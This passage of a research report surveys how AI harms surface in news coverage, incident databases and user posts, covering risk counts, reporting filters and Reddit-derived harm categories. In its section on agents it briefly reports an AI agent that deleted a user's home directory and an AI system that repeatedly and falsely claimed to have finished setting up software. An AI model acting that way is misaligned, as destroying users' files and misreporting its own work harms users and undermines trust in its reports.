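Earlier British research found a stronger tilt towards business. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Industry provided 33% of the sources and universities 17%, according to the Reuters Institute. The German figures do not prove that coverage has improved since then, because they come from another country, cover only text-generating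 AI and count repeat appearances.

Academics quoted in the news may not be independent of industry either. In a 2019 factsheet, the Reuters Institute counted how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with ties to industry received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of all mentions.

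The *New York Times* relied on industry even more heavily. Hanna Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* found that 67% of the people it quoted on AI worked in the commercial technology industry and 6% in civil society organisations. Her sample covered January to March 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. She adds that the newspaper often presented people from universities and civil society as "outside experts" or sceptics, regardless of what they were claiming. The imbalance extends to gender. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of the 4,132 sources it identified in Spanish articles from 2017 to 2021 were women.

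### Which risks the news covers

The most detailed count of risks in the news comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They searched GDELT, an index of online news, for English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used 40 search phrases, such as "facial recognition" and "chatbot", and found 921,057 links, of which 178,172 led to recognised news outlets. They could download only 31,252 of those articles, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration.

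The AI model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each harmful effect in a sentence. That left 12,385 articles with 36,793 negative impacts. GPT-4o assigned each impact to one of the MIT repository's seven domains. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each type of risk. An article can mention several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

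| Type of risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
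| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 | 12,385 |

Malicious use was the most covered risk in four of the countries, while social, economic and environmental harm was the most covered in the United States and South Africa. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the high South African figure may reflect the importance of social justice there. A simpler possible explanation is that one outlet, the *Daily Maverick*, published 148 of the 206 South African articles. The *Jerusalem Post* published 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. The figures for each of these two countries therefore mostly reflect one newsroom's choices.

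Human-computer interaction received the least coverage in every country. The category includes many of the harms that users are best placed to notice, such as trusting a system too much, becoming emotionally dependent on it, and handing over decisions they would rather make themselves. Part of the gap arises because the repository divides human-computer interaction into only two subcategories and social, economic and environmental harm into six, so more stories fit the latter. But misinformation and privacy also have two each, and journalists mentioned them in 19% and 15% of articles. GPT-4o was also least reliable at recognising human-computer interaction, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower than the measured 9%.

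Low coverage doesn't mean these harms are rare. When someone slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, reporters have no event to cover unless the dependence leads to a death or a lawsuit.

### News coverage and academic documents

Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with the documents behind the MIT repository. Malicious use ranked second in the news and third in the documents, appearing in 71% of them. Misinformation ranked fifth of seven in the news and last in the documents, appearing in 46%. Only the ranks are comparable, because academic frameworks are meant to list many risks while a news article usually deals with one or two. The researchers conclude that journalists put more weight on tangible effects on society, and that risk assessors can learn from the news what a society considers important. The differences in rank are small, however, and reflect different priorities among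 risks that the academics had already named.

Coverage is also a poor measure of how large a risk is. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used AI models to extract the implied lesson, such as a warning about greed or a promise of progress, from each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to draw cautionary lessons. But North American newspapers are also more negative about other subjects, and the gap shrank to 5 points after adjusting for the articles' negative tone. Counting warnings in North American newspapers would therefore measure their general negativity as well as the dangers of AI.

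### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-wing outlets. They also mentioned malicious use more often (43% versus 36%) and social, economic and environmental harm less often (26% versus 37%).

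GPT-4o put different concerns under the same heading, so these percentages don't show that right-wing journalists worry most about minorities. Right-wing outlets reported that ChatGPT's answers could be skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition linked her to a carjacking.

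Outlets also covered different harms within less political risk categories. On human-computer interaction, left-wing outlets wrote about doctors who accept an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, while right-wing outlets wrote about loneliness and the loss of human connection. A hospital would need to respond to the first harm and a mental health charity to the second. These differences suggest that reading across the political spectrum turns up more kinds of harm, but recording only the category name would leave those specific harms out.

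### Harms with no category

Sorting news into an existing taxonomy reveals little that the taxonomy lacks. To look for new categories, two of the same three researchers read a sample of 1,060 impacts themselves for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries. They started from a taxonomy that other researchers had built from eight government policies and 16 company policies, and added 16 categories for impacts that did not fit. The new categories included overreliance on AI, mental and emotional harm, environmental damage, disruption of services, authoritarian use of AI, and poor user experience.

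This is good evidence that news reports contain risks that official policies leave out, but weaker evidence that academic lists omit them, since the MIT repository already includes overreliance and environmental damage. GPT-4o also performed poorly when applying the new scheme to the other articles, so Allaham and colleagues reported results for only six of their 12 broad categories. One of the six, which combines overreliance, emotional harm and the loss of human qualities, appeared in 14% of articles, while environmental risks appeared in under 2%.

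Betts did start from the MIT taxonomy, and her New Zealand articles contained four risks that it lacks:

- loss of national control over data and, more broadly, of geopolitical sovereignty
- loss of Māori data sovereignty
- increased collection of information about users
- the removal of human contact from a service

Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, should govern data about their people, language and culture. The repository's privacy category covers systems that leak or infer sensitive information about individuals. Suppose an outside company trains a speech model on old Māori-language radio broadcasts, and the model reveals nothing sensitive about any individual. There is no privacy harm to record, but the community may object that the company is profiting from its language without having asked. Protecting individual speakers would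 not address that objection.

Betts may have found this risk partly because she included two Māori outlets. Most of her articles came from a database of New Zealand news, but she collected those from Te Ao Māori News and Radio Waatea by hand. Her presentation does not show how often the risk came up or which outlets raised it. If it was mainly these two, a search of the database alone could have missed it.

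*A snapshot of New Zealand news media reporting on AI*, Victoria University of Wellington's notice for a seminar by Betts, lists bias, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and AI-assisted cyberattacks as risks that New Zealand journalists rarely mentioned despite high academic or public concern. More articles mentioned benefits than risks. Betts's interviews suggest one reason: journalists who knew more about AI recognised more risks, including some that their sources had not raised. Those who knew less sometimes depended on academics to bring important risks to their attention, and industry sources could leave those risks out.

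### Can the news stand in for missing groups?

Allaham and colleagues make a reasonable case for using news in risk assessment. Journalists do not work for the developers, so they can publish findings that companies would rather keep quiet and talk to people expert panels would not invite. Journalists helped expose the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. American reporters investigated COMPAS, software that courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found it was biased against Black defendants.

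But these were long investigations, so they are weak evidence about the average article in a sample of 12,385. A reporter who spends months with the families affected by an algorithm can learn what they know, but counts of risks in the news also include articles rewritten from a press release in an afternoon, which mostly repeat what the company knows.

It also matters who described the harm. Allaham and colleagues counted risks and Lüders and colleagues counted speakers, but neither study recorded which speakers raised which risks. They therefore can't show whether articles that quote patients or tenants contain different risks from articles that quote executives. An article may report that AI discriminates against tenants without quoting one. The tenants then appear only as a vulnerable group named by someone else, as the elderly patients did in the hospital's risk register.

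Journalists' reliance on academics makes news less independent of expert lists than it looks. If a professor who helped write a risk framework also tells a reporter which risks matter, the article will match the framework because both reflect the same person's opinion. This influence seems to come more from personal contact than from official reports. None of the eight journalists Betts interviewed mentioned the International AI Safety Report.

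The samples are also narrow. The two largest studies of risks in the news used free English-language articles, and neither included Latin America. Allaham and colleagues included four English-language outlets from India and three from South Africa, so neither of their studies would include a complaint about a welfare algorithm that appeared only in a Hindi or Zulu newspaper. Research in other languages is possible. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers that found more critical coverage than researchers had assumed, though it looked at how journalists discussed AI and did not count risks.

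## Incident databases: which harms get recorded

The people who run incident databases save news stories about harm from AI, such as a story about a hospital's triage software. They group stories about the same event and add a short description, so that engineers, officials and researchers can look up what has already gone wrong. The original stories may soon be hard to find, as were most of the articles that Allaham and colleagues tried to download.

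### Three databases

The engineer Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating each other's mistakes with AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that he took the idea from aviation, which became safe by recording and studying its failures. American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents, but no such duty covered AI, so his team had to rely on incidents that had gained "sufficient notoriety", in the words of the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*.

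AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It has a broader scope than the AI Incident Database. One entry records that Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' images, which may be a controversy but not an incident.

The OECD runs the largest of the three, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIAAIC total in the table comes from Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The other totals come from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

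| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies entries | Anyone, mostly from news articles | Anyone | Software, from news articles |
| Who decides | Human editors | Human reviewers | AI models |
| What counts | An event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did | A sudden public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, plus controversies | An event or series of events that led to harm, or plausibly could |
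| Entries | 1,460 (2026) | 905 (May 2024) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor automatically finds incidents and hazards in the news. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's software retrieves the events tagged with AI terms, about 1,000 a day. A small AI model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then check the individual articles in the same way. Another model reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, the summary and the list of people affected. Between 10 and 30 entries a day remain (the OECD gives both figures). Nobody can yet submit a case directly, though the OECD is developing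 a way to do so.

### Who submits the reports

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but by May 2024 seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of its incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene. One of the seven was a label for all anonymous submitters, and another was AIAAIC. The most active individual, Daniel Atherton, had supplied 23%.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors of the database. Often one person had found many of the articles about an incident. One of these submitters told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. An incident may therefore have 30 articles because its submitter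 was diligent, not because it drew unusual public attention, so Richards and colleagues did not use the number of reports as a key factor in their analysis. They also suspect that the editors' interests partly explain why the database has so many entries on police software, including seven on ShotSpotter, which is used to locate gunfire.

The group of contributors has since grown. By 2026, 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues corresponded with them and learned that most came across incidents by reading the news. But the wider field is still small. McGregor is a co-author of that paper, as is Peter Slattery, who led the MIT repository. The people who compile lists of risks therefore overlap with those who record incidents, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

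### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and scope. They contrast two examples of harm. In one, an American chatbot's shocking output goes viral, and the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes. The researchers also name several biases that can act at any stage, though most are obviously associated with a particular one.

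A harm is easier to detect when it is visible in a single case. Anyone who reads a chatbot's harmful reply can tell that something is wrong, but a person who is refused a loan sees only their own refusal. A pattern of refusals by postcode appears only when someone with access to thousands of applications compares them.

Attribution means recognising that an AI system was at fault. This is easier when a chatbot's name is on the screen than when an applicant receives a refusal letter, which may not mention a model. She may assume that her income was too low.

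An incident database can include a harm only if someone documented it and kept the record. Users take screenshots of chatbot conversations, and regulators keep files on the self-driving car crashes they investigate. A lender, however, may replace its model before anyone identifies a pattern of harm in the model's decisions.

At the disclosure stage, the record has to reach someone who will report it. Companies often have the best records and a strong reason to keep them private, because people who sue a company can demand its internal documents. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Victims also differ in how much attention they can draw to a complaint and in whether reporters quote them. In Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated fake nude images of girls at their high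 school. Police never recovered an image, but parents contacted each other, held meetings and pressed the school to act. Richards and colleagues found 21 reports of how people had responded to the incident, among the most for any incident in the database.

Whether a harm gets recorded depends on where it is reported and in what language. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database's three most common sources were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and the *New York Times*. Some contributors search in other languages with Google Translate, but they could easily miss a local newspaper's story about the credit model. The reported harm must also fit the database's definition of an incident.

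### How the filters multiply

A harm is recorded only if it passes every filter, so modest differences in the pass rate at each stage can produce a very large difference in how many harms are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates, so the rates in this table are invented for illustration. Suppose the chatbot and the credit model each cause 10,000 harms.

| Filter | Chatbot: share that passes | Harms left | Credit model: share that passes | Harms left |
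|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 7,200 | 0.3 | 900 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 3,600 | 0.2 | 180 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.6 | 2,160 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Capture | 0.7 | 1,512 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Scope | 1.0 | 1,512 | 1.0 | 9 |

The two systems caused the same number of harms, but the chatbot has 168 times as many records. No single filter explains the gap. If people detected the credit model's harms as often as the chatbot's, the credit model would still have only 27 records instead of 9. Real harms would not drop out in such a regular pattern, because one entry can cover thousands of victims and one good investigation can get a harm through several filters at once.

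Mengesha and colleagues also worked through a real case, in which the losses seem to be far larger. They estimated that a chatbot encouraged a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They based this on OpenAI's reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and on its figures for how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. They then scaled these figures up to all chatbot users in the country. In the OECD monitor they found 77 matching entries for 2025, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles.

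These numbers measure different things, since most of the 4 million conversations probably led to no physical injury. The estimate also assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and that ordinary conversations go as badly as the difficult ones OpenAI examined, which probably makes it too high. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the monitor would have recorded very few of these conversations.

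The entries would also mislead anyone who used them to follow the trend. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77, nearly tenfold, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose only 1.7-fold. The number of conversations in which users sought help with such thoughts roughly tripled, so the average conversation seems to have become safer. The researchers put the probability of that conclusion at only 59%, because their inputs were rough.

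### Why slow harms are not incidents

A harm that people have noticed, blamed on AI and written about may still not fit a database's definition of an incident. AIAAIC's definition requires a "sudden" event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks editors to check that there was a specific event, that they can identify an AI system, that the system helped cause the event, that someone suffered harm or nearly did, and that the evidence is adequate. A voice-cloning scam that a bank clerk stops just before the victim sends the money can count as a near harm, but a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually does not.

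Suppose a university study finds that the lender refuses applicants from 20 postcodes twice as often as others with the same income. Under the guide, editors should file a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", a separate category for hazards and general concerns, so the credit model's nine records could fall to none. If an applicant sued and the court papers identified particular refusals, editors could accept the case as an incident, so whether a slow harm counts as one can depend on whether a victim can afford a lawyer.

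The nurse who guesses blood pressures on busy nights also has no incident to report, even if her colleagues have done the same hundreds of times. It becomes an incident only when somebody can point to a patient who was harmed, or nearly harmed, because of a guess.

The OECD's definition is wider, since it includes a "series of events", and its monitor also accepts hazards. But the monitor's software collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to assign later articles to a separate event. A harm that emerges over two years may therefore appear as several unrelated incidents.

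Which harms get recorded affects what researchers conclude about who suffers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied 499 incidents from AIAAC and the AI Incident Database in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Most of the incidents harmed people who did not use the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. But Li and colleagues point out that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking build up over time, rarely appear in such databases, and may fall largely on users. A complete record might show that users suffer a much larger share of the harm.

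Requiring specific events makes sense because people want to count them. The AI Incident Database contains a few broad entries, and they caused problems for Mengesha and colleagues. Their count of self-harm cases rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If editors admitted every trend and statistic, nobody could compare one year with the next. The rule is reasonable for a list of events, but it makes the list a poor measure of total harm.

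### 1,331 incidents and no child's account

Children depend heavily on other people to report what happens to them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The paper classifies each incident by the main harm to the child and by what went wrong.

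The largest group, with 475 incidents, involved harm to a child's dignity or identity, mostly through sexualised images. Another 409 involved psychological harm. Faults in the AI model itself were the main cause of 196 incidents, while 779 were mainly due to how people had designed, deployed or supervised the product. At a school near Baltimore, for example, software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. This ordinary software mistake became serious because no one checked the alert before police responded.

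All 1,331 accounts came from third parties, such as journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. Jiao and colleagues call the absence of children's own accounts "a substantive gap in the harm picture". Adults can report a handcuffing or a fake nude photograph fairly well, because there are witnesses or images. They are less likely to know that a child has stopped confiding in friends because she prefers a chatbot. The researchers classified 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use and 316 as sexualisation, but they warn that this ranking reflects what reaches the public, not which harm is more common.

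The researchers did not record which kind of third party had reported each incident, so they cannot show how much of the reporting depended on journalists, though 86% of the incidents came from a monitor that collects only news. They also did not interview children, so what children would have added is unknown. Two researchers working separately agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong, which makes the figures on causes tentative.

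### A common form

One proposed remedy is to standardise what an incident report contains. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, AI classification system and product recalls portal. They found 88 possible fields and kept 29. The seven mandatory fields are a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

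The form includes options for people whom news reports tend to miss. Submitters can identify themselves as users or as "an affected stakeholder", and the types of harm include psychological harm. If databases adopted the form and accepted direct submissions, they would capture more incidents, because an incident would no longer need news coverage to be recorded. Their scope might also widen slightly, because people can use the form to report hazards.

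But the framework is a data format, so it doesn't require anyone to report anything, and it doesn't address detection, attribution or recording. Two of its mandatory fields could even exclude some victims. The loan applicant would have to explain how AI was involved, which she may have no way of knowing, and provide supporting material. In the illustrative example, if a database captured every report, the credit model's total would rise from 9 to 18.

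### Direct reports from users and victims

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes systems through which companies, users, victims and others who know about an incident can report it to the institutions that oversee AI. A victim's complaint is itself a record, and it goes straight to the people collecting reports. Direct reporting could therefore increase recording, disclosure and capture together. If all three worked perfectly, 900 of the credit model's 10,000 harms would reach the database.

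The remaining 9,100 would still fail at detection or attribution, because people do not report a harm they have not noticed or do not connect with AI. Pooling complaints could help a little. A single refusal is not evidence of a pattern, but 300 complaints from the same few postcodes might lead a regulator to examine the lender.

The AI Incident Database invites the public to submit incidents, including doubtful ones, but its form asks for the web address of a source. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer official documents or independent reporting. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. A tenant whose evidence is an unpublished letter would first have to publish it. This protects the database from false claims, but it also means that opening the form to the public does not make it a service for victims.

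### Mandatory reporting

The OECD's *AI Incidents* says it starts with news reports because many incidents never become public. A legal duty to report would lead companies to disclose more incidents, and probably to record more, since they would need files to report from. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests that a mandatory repository under US federal oversight would provide first-hand, validated reports. Hospitals and electricity companies already have their own fault-reporting systems.

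Existing AI laws are much narrower. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of leading developers, and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI. Neither requires public disclosure. A regulator could therefore have full reports on the credit model that never appear in the public databases.

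McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they have decades of practice in sharing such data and companies object less. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security may make a law easier to pass, but it would leave the credit model out until later.

A duty to report also covers only what a company has noticed. Only the lender holds every application, so requiring it to look for patterns would uncover more harm than requiring it to report them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release but does not specify how to analyse the data. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too private or too widely spread for any system of incident reports to capture, and that these call for surveys and company data. For the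 credit model, that would mean comparing refusals across postcodes even if no one had complained.

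## End users: the harms they report and those they cannot see

End users, such as people who talk to a chatbot or work with triage software, see the system's output every day, whereas a loan applicant never sees the model used to reject her application. End users therefore notice many failures that no journalist would cover, but they usually know much less about how a company built the system or what it does with their data.

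### How a bad experience becomes evidence

The nurse who has to guess blood pressures could complain to the software's manufacturer, which can check its records and change the form. But people outside the company may never hear about the problem. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) add in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that a company's logs cover only its own product. The logs do not record harm to third parties, worries about what the company does with data, or the workarounds that people adopt elsewhere.

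If she posts about the problem on a public forum, nurses at other hospitals can reply that they guess too. She doesn't have to wait for anyone to ask, but nobody checks what she writes. A survey reaches people who would never complain or post, but the researchers choose the questions. Asking "Do you trust medical AI?" would probably not lead a nurse to mention the blood pressure field, but asking "What do you do when you have no reading?" might.

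She could also test the software. If it has a training mode, she could enter the same invented patient three times with different guesses and see whether the urgency score changes. Other people could repeat her test, and consumer organisations run larger ones. Researchers organise similar work with groups of users, called participatory audits. Rowe and colleagues say these audits give detailed insight into local concerns but are too slow, narrow and expensive to keep up with new AI products.

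### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, wanted to detect harms as soon as users began describing them. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums on the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They had picked the forums with the highest share of posts about harm from AI, and they left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then did most of the reading:

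1. It kept the posts that described a harm or worry connected with AI, which left 575,000.
2. It recorded who was harmed, who was using the AI and how serious the author seemed to think the harm was, and summarised each post in two or three sentences.
3. It extracted short phrases naming the problems, such as "API token leaks" or "black box user experience", for a total of 1.6 million.
4. It merged phrases that meant the same thing, 200 at a time, until 43,000 remained.
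5. It arranged the 20,000 most common of these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
6. It assigned each post to every category that fitted.

All this cost about $3,500 in computing. The researchers wrote the model's instructions but did not give it an existing taxonomy to follow, so the results are more useful for finding gaps than those of the news studies that sorted articles into the MIT repository's categories.

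User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts. It includes slow responses, paywalls and minor annoyances, which the researchers mostly regard as ordinary product complaints. Hallucinations (false information that an AI model presents as fact) and other inaccuracies came next, with 16%. Psychological distress accounted for 14%. A post could belong to several categories.

The fifth step dropped the 23,000 least common phrases, so a serious harm that only a few people described could disappear before the model created any categories.

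### How accurate the sorting was

Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts did not describe an AI harm, and one of the rejected posts did. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts may not belong in the collection. The researchers accepted this because they preferred to collect too many posts and remove the irrelevant ones later.

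The one wrongly rejected post could represent many more. The model rejected almost 5.2 million posts, so if it was wrong about one in 50, it missed about 100,000 descriptions of harm. A single post is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but the model's success rate at finding harms in the full collection could be much lower than the reported 97%, which comes from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts.

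The later steps were more accurate. In 93% of cases, the summary described a harm that appeared in the post, and 89% of the category labels were correct. However, the two researchers checking the labels agreed only 72% of the time before discussing them, because many posts were vague and the categories overlapped.

None of these checks tested whether the posts were true. One job applicant spent nearly an hour recording interview answers, was rejected within five minutes, and concluded that an AI system had judged their expressions and intonation. The speed suggests nobody watched the recording, but the applicant could only guess what the software had measured. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat posts as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm.

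### Four privacy harms

The MIT repository has one subcategory for loss of privacy, while the Reddit taxonomy distinguishes four privacy harms. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them.

| Harm | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | Someone who used a chatbot as a therapist has deleted the account but is terrified that the chats will leak |
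| Surveillance and tracking | 21,638 | A smart home device comments on emotion in its owner's voice |
| Training on data without consent | 8,091 | An email provider trains AI on a customer's messages by default |
| Leaks of business data or code | 6,896 | A junior developer pastes more than 200 customer records into a chatbot |

These harms need different remedies. The person who confided in the chatbot needs to know whether deletion is permanent. The email customer needs a way to opt out, and other users complain that their privacy settings revert after software updates. The developer's employer needs to control what staff paste into chatbots.

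The four harms are less new than they look. Rowe and colleagues say the MIT taxonomy omits violations of consent to training, but their own comparison partly places them under the taxonomy's category for devaluation of human effort. The posts mainly add detail, as the nurse's account would in the hospital example.

Many of the posts also describe fears. The chatbot user's conversations had not leaked, as far as anyone knew. The researchers reasonably count such anxiety as a harm in itself, but their figures are a poor guide to how often chatbots leak data.

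The posts are similarly detailed about work. One delivery driver accepted an order at 2:45 and was told to collect it by 2:43, and the app then lowered the driver's punctuality score. Office workers described executives who didn't understand what AI could do but ordered them to use it, leaving the workers to figure out how and to correct its output. Introducing AI in phases planned with staff might prevent some of this, a remedy that a general warning about job losses would not suggest.

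Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, an AI system repeatedly reported that it had finished setting up a user's software, but the user tested the software and found that part of it did not exist. Users notice a missing folder quickly, but they may not discover a false report of success unless they check.

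### Grief for a discontinued companion

Some people form strong attachments to a chatbot and grieve when the company changes or withdraws it. The Reddit collection contains 8,477 posts about this, or 1.5% of the total. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

The number of posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after complaints, then retired it permanently in February 2026, and the posts jumped again. There were smaller rises when Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models in April and May 2026. Some users wrote as if someone had died. Others rejected that description, including one who did not want an "AI friend" and just missed the model's tone.

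The nearest category in the MIT repository is overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. But a person can depend on a chatbot for years before the company withdraws it, and a warning against attachment does little for someone who is already attached. Recent design research recommends advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a way to save conversations. Rowe and colleagues think these measures would meet the needs users expressed most often.

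This is the study's best example of a harm that users identified and expert lists omitted. Researchers already knew of it, since Rowe and colleagues cite earlier work on the distress that changes to companion apps can cause, but that knowledge had not reached the lists. The 8,477 posts show that the harm exists and when it occurred, and they appeared within days of each change. They do not show how many people were grieving, because one person can post many times and most people never post. More than half of the posts came from three forums.

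### What expert lists cover better

Two members of the research team compared their taxonomy with the MIT repository's 24 subcategories. They judged that the taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm and AI welfare.

Where the two taxonomies partly match, the Reddit one also omits risks that the experts include. It covers cyberattacks but not weapons development, and companies that don't explain their decisions but not the difficulty of understanding how an AI model reaches its output. Some posts did raise the missing subjects, but too few for the model sorting the posts to create categories for them.

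More than 70% of the Reddit posts described harm to the person posting. People can report that an agent deleted their files, but they can't report from personal experience that a few companies are gaining too much power. Reddit users are also younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than the general population, and the researchers tested their method only in English. A retired woman who speaks only Portuguese and was misled by her bank's chatbot would be unlikely to appear in the data.

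### What 960 Americans noticed

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 to test which problems people think of when they imagine using AI (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). They used 12 failure modes from their earlier study of 499 incidents. A failure mode is a recurring way that an AI system, or the people who build or use it, can cause harm.

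The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot called Waso, and eight AI specialists reviewed which failure mode each one represented. Each participant read one scenario. Half saw only a task, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong, such as Waso giving a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, and rated how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

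People who saw only the task mostly named faults they could find by reading the output. About 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory answers, and 27% mentioned hallucinations. They rarely mentioned how developers collect and use data, although several scenarios were about that. In one, a bored user asks Waso for fun places to visit, and Waso replies with a real person's name, address and phone number.

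People who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often than users did. One non-user said generative AI was built on "the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Li and colleagues suggest that such concerns may lead some people to avoid AI. If so, a company that asks only its users about risks will hear less about data collection. The sample contained only about 60 non-users, so this finding is tentative.

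The survey is better evidence of which harms come to mind than of which harms people know about. Someone asked for one thing that could go wrong may answer "it could make something up" even if they know that AI companies collect personal data. Most scenarios also asked participants to imagine being the user, which may have made them less likely to think of malicious use. Almost all participants (93%) already used generative AI, and 85% used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey.

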